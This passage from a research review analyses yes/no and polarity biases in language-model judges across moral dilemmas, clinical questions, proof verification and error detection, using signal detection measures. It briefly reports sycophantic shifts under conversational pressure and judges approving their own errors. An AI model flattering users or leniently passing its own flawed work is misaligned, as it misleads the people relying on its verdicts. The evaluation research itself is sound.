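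The earlier comparison of the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this baseline. Over both questions, a consistent model would answer "yes" 50% of the time. Braun does not report this share, but the published English counts give 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, 60% for Mistral-24B, 64% for Gemma-2-27B, 65% for Llama-3.3-70B and 49% for GPT-4o. Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and none clearly leans towards "no".

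The result would change if the table's "yes" and "no" labels for the "disagree" question were the wrong way round, and one passage in the paper does describe those responses as inverted. But GPT-4o's responses show that the labels are correct, because reversing them would lower its accuracy on the task about soliciting customers from 95% to 5%.

A yes-lean also explains only part of the results. The appendix splits the counts by the right answer, which shows that judges misread the negation in some tasks. Gemma-2-27B handled "Do you disagree?" well when the subject was liability, answering "yes" for 16% of the clauses with a cap and 93% of those without one. With definitions it mostly answered backwards, saying "yes, I disagree" for 76% of the real definitions but only 36% of the other sentences.

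On the definitions task, by contrast, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to "Do you disagree?" for more than 98% of the real definitions and 98% of the other sentences. Misreading can't explain this, because under "Do you agree?" the model separated the two groups quite well, answering "yes" for 96% of definitions and 15% of the rest. A reflexive "yes" fits better, though it may be specific to this phrase and task, since the model's combined share of "yes" on the liability clauses was only 53%.

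### Moral proposals and medical questions

Small models can also reject both statements in a pair. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, cited earlier in the discussion of true opposites, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store".

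In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, four small open-weight models agreed with the "should" proposals 24% of the time and with the "should not" proposals about 23% of the time. For a consistent judge, the two figures would add up to about 100%. The total was 54 points short of that before rounding, which is a large no-lean, although the paper discusses it as acquiescence. Eight American commercial models were 8 points short, while four Chinese models were 16 points over, a modest yes-lean. The groups differ in size and in how the researchers ran them, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with where the models come from.

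The view that an action is permissible but not required explains very little of the no-lean. Someone who holds this view can reject both "should" and "should not" without contradiction, but human coders who read 198 of the responses found it in only one.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at longer answers. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". A separate model recorded each answer's conclusion about which way the evidence pointed. A model's two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when it received the positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when it received one positive and one negative question. Agreement dropped for all eight models.

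The framing accounts for about four points of the disagreement. The other 24 points appeared when the question was repeated with the same wording. Without that repetition, a researcher might have attributed all 28 points to the negative wording. The noise is this large partly because Yun and colleagues left the models at their default temperatures and used another model to interpret each long answer.

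The pairs also test more than polarity. Some studies can show that a treatment is good for a condition while others show that it is harmful, so "yes" may be right whether the question asks about benefit or harm. Other pairs begin with "My friend said X worked great" or "My friend said X didn't work", which introduces someone's opinion and possibly sycophancy. Agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7% in conversations that built up this kind of pressure over four turns, and from 75.4% to 72.4% for single questions. The study measures whether conclusions change, so it provides no evidence about whether models lean towards "yes" or "no".

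### When the response changes but the assessment does not

There is evidence that when a judge gives contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, it has often assessed the item the same way both times, and that the error occurs when the model turns its assessment into a word.

In the moral dilemmas, the models had to give their decision before their reasoning. In 13% of the responses that human coders read, the reasoning supported the opposite decision. The share was 32% for the small open-weight models.

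*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a similar failure in judges that check Korean support dialogues against a list of rules. The researchers wrote the same requirement as an affirmative rule and as a negated one. Agreement fell for the negated rules, and far more when the rules were in Korean than in English. In one example, the model's rationale correctly described what had happened in the dialogue, but the model then applied the negated rule the wrong way round and gave the wrong verdict. Checking the rationale would not have caught this mistake.

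*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence from inside the models. It fitted a readout that predicts a model's yes/no verdict from its internal activity, then applied the readout while the model was processing the negated question. On items where the two verdicts disagreed, the readout still predicted the original verdict with a score of 0.953, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model had reassessed the item, the readout should have followed the new verdict. The internal activity was nearly the same for both questions in the middle layers and diverged only in the later ones, closer to the output.

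This matches what Laubrock found for negated statements, where the model had the information internally but didn't use it in its response. It also suggests that a judge with a high inconsistency rate may be better at assessing answers than its verdicts indicate. This won't be true of every contradiction, because in the borderline jailbreak example GPT-5's written assessment changed along with its response.

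### The same models lean in different directions

The direction of the bias looked simpler in early work on questionnaires than it does now. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave language models a 50-item personality test with opposed statements, such as ones about being extraverted and being introverted, each answered on a five-point scale. Their "agree bias" is the average score on the statements that count towards a trait minus the average on the reversed statements, whose scores are flipped first. A respondent who fully agrees with everything gets 4. The average for about a million people who took the test online was close to zero. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both got 1.5.

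By contrast, Braun recounts that Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found no consistent pattern in models of the same period. They turned 176 survey questions into yes/no form by adding phrases like "wouldn't you say". These phrases make the result hard to interpret because they encourage agreement and are as ambiguous as "Don't you agree?".

Studies of ordinary factual questions have since found leans both ways. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 models on two sets of questions for which "yes" was right exactly half the time. Without instructions or examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on 2,100 questions about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Three of the four leaned towards "no" on 2,056 questions about briefly described situations, also without instructions or examples. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the lean in some cases.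 Models from the same family leaned the same way when the question set and type of prompt were the same, and models trained to follow instructions leaned less than their base versions.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a follow-up on newer models that is mainly about correcting such leans, found more uniform results, with all 12 models leaning moderately towards "no" on about 6,600 questions. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found a negative lean in yes/no decisions on complex reasoning tasks. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that models gave more negative judgments when choosing between two options than when using a continuous scale.

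These three papers are consistent with Braun's original claim but do not establish it, because a surplus of "no" on questions of a single polarity may reflect strict verdicts instead of a preference for the word. Some of Lu and colleagues' negative judgments were also about the sentiment of a text, where "negative" describes the text and does not mean "no". In Braun's study, reversing the question suggested a lean toward "yes".

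Three of the judges in Hwang and colleagues' study also appear in Braun's, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives the share of "yes" verdicts over both halves of the reversed pairs, so 50% means no lean. As before, the figures for Braun's study come from adding the published counts for "agree" and "disagree".

| Model | Hwang and colleagues, English | Braun, English | Braun, German | Braun, Polish |
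|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 49% | 50% | 66% |
| Mistral-24B | not tested | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | not tested | 64% | 58% | 53% |

In English, the two studies agree on the direction of the effect for all three shared models, despite their opposite headline findings, but differ widely on its size. Braun's models could not reason before answering, and "Do you disagree that ...?" is a more awkward reversal than "Is the text non-toxic?", so both the lean and the misreading were more likely to appear.

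The agreement doesn't extend much further. GPT-4o is almost exactly balanced in English and German but says "yes" 66% of the time in Polish. Mistral-24B leans towards "yes" in two languages and towards "no" in the third. Translation may explain part of this, because the Polish reversal asks whether the reader "denies" that a clause is abusive, and each of these languages has only one task. Llama 3.1 8B also changes direction within English. It leans towards "yes" on both sets of reversed pairs but was among the models that leaned towards "no" on Bhatt and Ivanova's factual questions.

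A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's lean in a published table holds for another task. It is much safer to assume that reversing the question will change some verdicts, since it did for every judge that Hwang and colleagues, Braun, and Yun and colleagues tested. Comparing a judge's verdicts on a question and its reversal measures the resulting lean, but doesn't separate the sources that *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* distinguishes.

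## Separating the word, its position and the act of affirming

When a prompt ends with "Answer only with yes or no", "yes" is both the first option printed and the answer that affirms the proposition in question. A judge that answers "no" too often may therefore favour the word "no", the option printed last, or the act of denying. A developer can correct for position by printing "no or yes" instead, or for the word by having the judge reply with a letter, but each change leaves the other two preferences uncorrected.

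### A lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, asked language models to make or advise on decisions in realistic moral dilemmas, and compared them with people. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording of the question. The 474 people showed no such lean. A further study, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, found the same difference between models and people.

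Cheung told the news site 404 Media that the result was "quite surprising, because it's not something that's shown in humans". People did not show this bias in these dilemmas, but in surveys they do tend to lean towards agreement.

The models also preferred not to act, and this omission bias was stronger than people's. Answering "no" means doing nothing when the question is whether to act, but not when the question is reversed. Omission bias, like leniency, is a preference for a verdict, so it affects the average across the two versions of the question but doesn't explain the difference between them.

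### A stance measured without yes or no

Haonan Huang separated the difference into its components in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (July 2026, revised in November). Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The 20 dilemmas come from the materials of Cheung and colleagues, 19 of them word for word. Each sets an action that cost-benefit reasoning favours against one that follows a moral rule.

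Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas. The million trials make the figures for each dilemma precise, but they can't make up for the small number of dilemmas. In a simulation, Huang's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. The largest effects are several times their margins of error, so this shortfall matters mainly for the small effects.

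These are also moral choices with no known right answer, so Huang could not compute a TPR or a d' for them. Huang did not test whether a model leans the same way when it grades answers.

To find out where a model stands without a yes/no question, Huang asked how morally acceptable each course was, on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Some versions asked how right the course was or how far one should take it, and some ran the scale backwards. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model's stance on a dilemma is

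θ = average rating of the cost-benefit course − average rating of the alternative

A model that rates the two courses 0.8 and 0.3 has a θ of +0.5, and a θ of zero is a tie. Wording affects these ratings too. On a scale from −1 to +1, versions typically disagreed by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. That is small compared with the largest yes/no effects, which reach 0.9.

### Swapping the printed order

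Huang's basic reversed pair changes one word. The prompt asks "Do you APPROVE ...?" or "Do you OPPOSE ...?", naming the cost-benefit course each time. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses this course when "yes" is the way to choose it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. The average and difference of the pair are then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the average, rescaled to run from −1 to +1 like θ. Again, b is the yes/yes share minus the no/no share, so b is −1 for a model that always answers "no".

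Huang asked both questions again with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". If b₁ is the difference when "yes" comes first and b₂ the difference when "no" does, then

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2

position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2

A preference for a word has the same effect in both orders, so it stays in the average of b₁ and b₂. A preference for a position favours "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so it cancels in the average and appears in half the difference, the position term. A negative position term means the model favours the option printed last.

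The table gives the results for six models without reasoning. The values of b₂ follow from the published word and position terms, and the last column comes from a separate test with letters.

| Model | b₁ ("yes or no") | b₂ ("no or yes") | Word | Position | Affirming (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.48 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
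| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

In the usual order, Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" to only about 5% of the questions instead of half. About three quarters of this lean comes from the word term. The estimate is incomplete because the model often replied with something other than a bare "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets of four prompts were complete.

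Testing only one printed order can be very misleading. With Haiku 4.5, a researcher would report a very strong lean towards "no" if the prompt always printed "yes or no", but almost none if it always printed "no or yes". Huang found much the same with question pairs in the style of Cheung and colleagues. Haiku's surplus of no/no pairs over yes/yes pairs fell from 94 points to 22 when "no" came first, although Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 94 to 79. Some of the lean that Cheung and colleagues found could therefore be due to position, but they tested older models.

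Neutrality can't be the main explanation, even though a neutral model could say "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" without contradicting itself. By Huang's count, Sonnet 4.5 was close to a tie on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini on 17, yet their word terms were −0.70 and +0.01.

### Replacing the words with letters

The word term still combines the effect of the word "yes" with the effect of affirming, because "yes" affirms in either order. To separate them, Huang had the models reply with a letter. One version of the prompt reads: "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no". The supplement to the paper shows that a letter has the affirmative role only because the prompt defines it as "yes", so choosing that letter in reply to "Do you OPPOSE ...?" affirms opposition. The word "yes" therefore still appears in the prompt, though no longer in the response.

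The verb, the assignment of letters and the printed order each take two values, which gives eight versions. Huang scored a response +1 if it was the letter for "yes" and −1 if it was the letter for "no", and averaged the scores over all eight. A model with a firm opinion affirms under one verb and denies under the other, so its opinion cancels. A preference for the letter A cancels because A means "yes" in half the versions, and a preference for the first option cancels in the same way. The average therefore reflects only a preference for affirming or denying.

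The letters have to be swapped because labels themselves affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral responses were highly sensitive to changes as simple as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

For Sonnet 4.5, the affirming term was only +0.04, but the model had a clear preference for B, at 0.40. This preference varied with how much the labels resembled "yes" and "no". It was 0.23 for the second of the labels 1 and 2, 0.60 for "I do not" over "I do", and 0.71 for the Chinese word for "no" over the one for "yes". Each label meant "yes" in some prompts and "no" in others, so the model was following the negative word even when it stood for "yes". The number of dilemmas with usable responses fell from 18 for the numerals to eight for the Chinese words, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still,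 the results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 favours the word "no" itself and has no particular preference for denying.

GPT-5.6-Luna has the opposite profile. On ordinary reversed pairs its difference was −0.08, compatible with zero, and swapping the printed order revealed very little. With letters as labels, its affirming term was +0.42, meaning it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time. The term was also positive with four other sets of labels.

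Huang describes this as a lean that ordinary reversed pairs conceal. That would require the word "no" to pull Luna by about 0.45 in the other direction, cancelling the lean. The other labels give little sign of such a pull. Luna had almost no preference between the Chinese words for "yes" and "no" (+0.02), and it favoured "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). The letter format may therefore create the lean instead of exposing it. Swapping the meanings of English "yes" and "no" would test this more directly, but that pair was not among the five sets of labels that Huang crossed in full.

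The result also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the experiment with a pair of questions about the two courses of action, so that "yes" endorsed one course in the first question and the other in the second. Luna's affirming term fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is no longer distinguishable from zero, and its difference on yes/no pairs went from −0.08 to −0.35. Sonnet 4.5's difference hardly changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's lean therefore depends on both the model and the pair of questions. If judges behave similarly, a profile measured with "Is this answer incorrect?" may not hold for "Does this answer contain an error?".

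### How a decisive model hides its susceptibility

When a model's stance on a dilemma was clear, both halves of the pair usually led to the same decision. Near a tie they split, and for any one model they mostly split in the same direction. Huang described this with a logistic model:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how much the wording shifts the model's stance, and s sets how sharply the decision follows the stance. A small s means a decisive model. The table applies the formulas to two invented models with the same susceptibility, m = −0.1.

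| Stance θ | Less decisive (s = 0.2): p₊, p₋ | b | Decisive (s = 0.05): p₊, p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38, 0.62 | −0.24 | 0.12, 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.73, 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.98, 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.92, 0.97 | −0.05 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00 |

The decisive model appears unbiased on clear-cut dilemmas but three times as biased as the other model on close ones. Whether a test set is borderline enough to reveal a lean therefore depends partly on the model.

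Nearly all the dilemmas were close for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which made them a demanding test, yet its estimated susceptibility to the word was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. It was still biased, with an affirming term of +0.22 with letters. Gemini 3 Flash had an equally small difference, −0.03, but only three of its dilemmas were close. In the fitted model, this result comes from a pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards the first option, both mostly hidden by firm opinions, but these estimates are very uncertain with so few close cases. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that its susceptibility could not be estimated precisely.

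The pattern fits a moved threshold better than a reflex, which would also affect clear-cut cases. Sonnet 4.5 is harder to classify because its estimated shift of −0.88 is about as large as its strongest stances, so it would say "no" to nearly everything under either explanation. Huang treats only the direction of that estimate as reliable.

Huang also tested the formulas on ten new dilemmas, recording predictions for Haiku 4.5 before looking at its yes/no responses. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49; for position, they were −0.37 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for the position term, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The fit explains how a lean can disappear from a test, but it has not yet proved good at forecasting.

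### What reasoning changes

Letting models reason before answering reduced the largest yes/no differences. The difference went from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.42 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. Both the word and position terms shrank in Sonnet 4.5.

In other models, reasoning affected only some of the components. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position term went from −0.13 to −0.02 at maximum reasoning, while its word term stayed at about −0.15. Luna's affirming term fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort, but its difference on ordinary reversed pairs stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A developer who looked only at those pairs would have concluded that reasoning had no effect. Reasoning introduced a lean in GPT-5.4-mini, where the difference rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort and was still +0.11 at high effort.

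Models can skip reasoning even when asked for it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Luna on 60.5%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), it typically used seven tokens. So a comparison of reasoning settings can show "no effect" because the model did not reason.

Huang ran Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning about two weeks after the other settings. Separate checks found that one measure of its position effect roughly halved between June and August under the same model name, while its yes/no bias on the same prompts stayed the same. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning on position could therefore come from a change in the hosted service.

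### Decisions in prose

If the response format causes the bias, one option is to remove the format. Huang told the models to state in their own words what they would do, without a yes, a no or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then separately read each response and recorded which course of action it chose, or that it chose neither.

The models rarely avoided the choice, though they could have. Both transcribers recorded the same definite decision for 97.5% of the 23,035 responses. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one transcriber found a decision and the other did not. Swapping the order of the options in the transcribers' prompts, or giving the options neutral labels, didn't reverse any decision.

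Huang also read 120 responses, selected for their difficulty, without seeing the transcribers' labels. Huang almost never disagreed with a transcriber about which course a response chose, but disagreed more often about whether it had chosen one at all. On that question, Huang agreed with the Claude transcriber 88% of the time and with the GPT transcriber 78% of the time.

The decisions stated in prose had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded stance across dilemmas, over the 21 configurations that Huang tested this way. They correlated just as strongly with the yes/no answers averaged over both polarities and both printed orders. The balanced yes/no questions therefore ranked dilemmas by how strongly a model favours one course about as well as prose did. A correlation can't show whether prose has a lean of its own, because a constant shift towards one course would leave it unchanged.

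## Confirming an answer and searching it for errors

If one faulty step makes a solution incorrect, "Is it correct?" and "Does it contain an error?" sort solutions into the same two groups, but they prompt different work. A judge has to find that every step holds to confirm a solution but needs only one bad step to reject it, and anyone can check that step without reading the rest. Suppose the model that got 418 for 17 × 24 added 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78. The verdict "incorrect, because 17 × 4 is 68" takes seconds to verify, while verifying "correct" requires checking the whole solution.

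The longer a correct solution is, the more likely a judge searching it for errors is to object to a good step and reject the solution. Suppose a judge checks a 20-step solution one step at a time, catches a bad step 70% of the time and wrongly objects to 2% of good steps. If its mistakes are independent, it rejects 80% of solutions with one bad step, but it accepts only 67% of correct ones (0.98^20). If it objected to 5% of good steps, it would accept only 36% of correct solutions.

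### Three different requests

A plain reversed question, such as "Does this solution contain an error?", changes only the polarity and includes no instruction about how hard to look. It could still affect the search if judges resemble the people in Krosnick's account, who start by looking for reasons to agree with whatever claim is in the question.

A search instruction specifies what the judge should do, such as go through the steps in order and quote the first one that fails. It can accompany a question of either polarity, so a researcher who replaces "Is it correct?" with "Check every step. Does it contain an error?" both reverses the question's polarity and adds a search instruction.

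Asking a model to find the error presupposes that there is one. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six older models students' solutions to mathematics problems and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54% of the school-level solutions and 39% of the harder ones, compared with 18% and 10% for random guessing. With a correct solution to compare against, it reached 64% and 44%. Whether a model could solve the problem itself made little difference to whether it found the student's mistake. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the results can't show how often a model would report an error in a correct one. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d' or c.

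### What a search instruction adds

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two older open-weight models review them. A typical error was a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract where the results reported 2.25. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also included instructions to check the abstract against the results and the claims about figures against the figures, they detected 22.2%.

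A detection counted only if the review gave the location and nature of the error, so general harshness would not have earned credit. But a reviewer that raises more objections of every kind will also hit more of the planted errors. Ruling this out requires a count of unfounded objections to clean papers under the same prompt, and Alharbi had the clean papers reviewed only under the ordinary one. Without that count, it is impossible to compute d' or c, or to tell whether the models became better at spotting errors or only readier to object. Unfounded objections are a real possibility, since half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received. The instruction also named the kinds of mismatch that Alharbi had planted, so it may help less with unanticipated errors.

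In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. With a standard prompt, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases it filled in a missing argument and then accepted the proof. Both mistakes are natural when a judge reads a proof to confirm it.

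Naik and colleagues had a coding agent develop 12 prompts to counter these mistakes. Proof Repair asks the judge to look for repairs the proof needs and to mark the proof incorrect if it needs any, so the judge's tendency to fill gaps helps it detect errors. Extreme Skeptic makes "incorrect" the default verdict. For 137 of 140 faulty proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led the judge to the known error.

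Used individually, however, these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues call a rejected correct proof a false positive, so their 37.3% corresponds to a TPR of 62.7%. They plot each prompt's miss rate but do not list the values, so d' and c cannot be calculated exactly. Overall, strict prompts such as Extreme Skeptic missed few errors but rejected many correct proofs, and lenient prompts did the opposite, which is the pattern a moving threshold would produce. A strict step-by-step prompt from an earlier benchmark similarly brought missed errors close to zero in most models, but GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points because the model rejected so many correct proofs.

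Combining prompts improved the judge's ability to tell correct proofs from faulty ones. Naik and colleagues ran a revised set of eight prompts in 12 calls and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 14% of correct proofs and wrongly accepted 14% of faulty ones, which gives a d' of 2.16 and a c of zero. Both error rates were lower than with an ordinary prompt, and a change of threshold alone can't lower both. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt helped little, so the gain came from examining the proof in separate calls, not from a longer list of things to check.

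### Better judgment or more rejection

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, report both error rates for three prompts, so d' and c can be compared directly. They started with step-by-step justifications of moral judgments, each about a picture and a short text. They then damaged some of the justifications by deleting a step that the conclusion needed (an omission), negating an earlier claim (a contradiction) or adding an unsupported detail (a hallucination).

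The generic prompt simply asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which was present, if any. The omission-targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing. In the table, a positive c means the judge leans towards rejection.

| Prompt | Clean chains accepted (TPR) | Omissions caught (TNR) | Omissions: d' | Omissions: c | Contradictions: d' | Hallucinations: d' |
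|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 80% | 31% | 0.35 | −0.67 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Taxonomy | 80% | 79% | 1.65 | −0.02 | 2.90 | 3.17 |
| Omission-targeted | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | +0.64 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The judge caught far more omissions with the taxonomy prompt than with the generic one and rejected no more clean chains, so it became better at telling clean chains from faulty ones. The change in c is consistent with this, because c is measured from a midpoint that moves when the judge separates the two kinds of chain better. If the TPR stays the same, c changes by exactly half the change in d'.

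The omission-targeted prompt mostly made the judge more likely to reject. Compared with the taxonomy prompt, it caught 11 more omissions in every 100 but rejected 30 more clean chains in every 100, and d' fell for all three kinds of error. It also did worse on contradictions than the generic prompt when false alarms are counted. With the omission-targeted prompt, the judge caught 82% of contradictions but rejected half of the clean chains, while with the generic prompt it caught 75% and rejected a fifth. Park and colleagues describe the detection of contradictions and hallucinations as largely insensitive to the prompt because it never dropped below 75%, but this does not account for false alarms.

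Part of the gain from the taxonomy prompt may come from its definitions. A missing premise is not obviously a "factual or logical error", so under the generic prompt the judge may have detected some omissions without counting them as errors. The definitions can't explain the whole gain, because a contradiction is clearly a logical error, and d' for contradictions nearly doubled too.

People also find omissions hard. Park and colleagues asked 800 participants the generic question, and the participants caught 39% of omissions and objected to 15.5% of clean chains. These rates give a d' of 0.75 and a c of −0.64. The participants' objections also depended on the conclusion. They reported an error in 4% of clean chains that ended in the benchmark's moral verdict and in 27% of those that ended in the opposite verdict.

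None of these experiments isolates polarity. Alharbi, Naik and colleagues, and Park and colleagues each varied the instructions without putting both plain questions to the same judge. Hwang and colleagues did put both to the same judge, but their four tasks included neither mathematics nor code. The results therefore don't show how much simply reversing the question would change a grader's verdicts on proofs or programs.

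### An early model of leniency

Judges already had trouble detecting missing content in 2024, when Thakur and colleagues tested them on trivia. GPT-4 rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" and "Mary" for the Tudor monarchs Edward VI and Mary I. The researchers concluded that judges tend to approve answers when in doubt.

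Their two-parameter model, described earlier, was an early attempt to separate this tendency (P₊) from accuracy (P_c). Its weakness is that it counts every lean as lost ability. Llama-2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and GPT-4 one of 0.87, which makes GPT-4 look like a much better judge. Signal detection theory gives another reading. The published parameters imply these rates:

| Judge | P_c | P₊ | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
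|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% | 3.1 | −1.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% | 3.1 | −0.20 |

On these figures, the two judges separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well and differed mainly in their thresholds. The d' for Llama-2 70B is uncertain, because with a TPR so close to 100%, rounding alone could change it by 0.2. Which of the two readings fits better depends on why Llama-2 70B approved so many answers. If it approved some regardless of their content, the two-parameter model describes it better. Its approval of "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to trivia questions suggests that it sometimes did.

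### Proposing an error and then checking it

A judge can keep much of the benefit of searching if it checks its own objections. Suppose the judge of the 20-step solution rechecks each step it objected to, and dismisses 90% of its unfounded objections and 10% of its sound ones. It would then accept 96% of correct solutions instead of 67%, and reject 64% of faulty ones instead of 80%. Its d' would rise from 1.26 to 2.13.

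Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify on this principle. It splits a solution into parts, splits those again, and searches for errors in the whole and in each part. It then checks each proposed error in 16 separate calls, each of which classifies the error as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if, for any one error, the share of checks that classify it as serious reaches a set threshold.

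Nie and colleagues tested whether specific errors are easier to judge than whole solutions by comparing AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random faulty item as more suspect than a random sound one. AUROC does not depend on the judge's threshold for calling an item faulty. On research-level proofs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. If the ratings of faulty and sound items have equal spreads, these values correspond to a d' of about 0.66 and 1.81.

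That comparison overstates how well the method works because it leaves out the errors that the search never proposes. A fairer test is how many faulty solutions the complete system rejects while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The alternative was to have the same model judge the whole solution 16 times and count the votes.

| Problems | Faulty solutions rejected: repeated judgments | Faulty solutions rejected: OSVerify |
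|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| First Proof (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% |

Both methods had the same cap on wrongful rejections, so OSVerify did not win by rejecting more freely. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which makes the absolute figures for both methods optimistic. OSVerify needs many more calls, but on the research-level proofs it stayed ahead when both methods had the same computing budget. Nie and colleagues call a rejected valid solution a false negative, while Naik and colleagues, in the proof-checking study, call it a false positive.

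With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions held after revision, so for these preprints a judge could defensibly answer yes both when asked whether the main conclusion is correct and when asked whether the paper contains errors.

### Errors the judge would make itself

Searching for errors helps less when the judge shares the misconception behind them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open-weight models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, including its own, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis controlled for how permissive each judge was in general and how convincing each model's errors were.

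All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a judge that would accept half of the other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. The judges may be repeating their mistakes rather than favouring their own work. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, they repeated the same error or gave a compatible one 79.0% of the time. A model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again as a judge. Because this comparison used only wrong answers, it cannot provide separate values of d' and c for a judge's own work and other models' work.

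Jin and colleagues give both error rates for models that judged all their own answers, right and wrong. Averaged over the five datasets, the published rates imply that the judges accepted about 84% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones, which are the false positives in this study (the overall figure in the text is 71.0%). These average rates correspond to a d' of only 0.38 and a c of −0.80, so the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to approve.

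Some approvals seem to have involved little checking of the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image of the same kind, 66% of the incorrect approvals and 70% of the correct ones remained.

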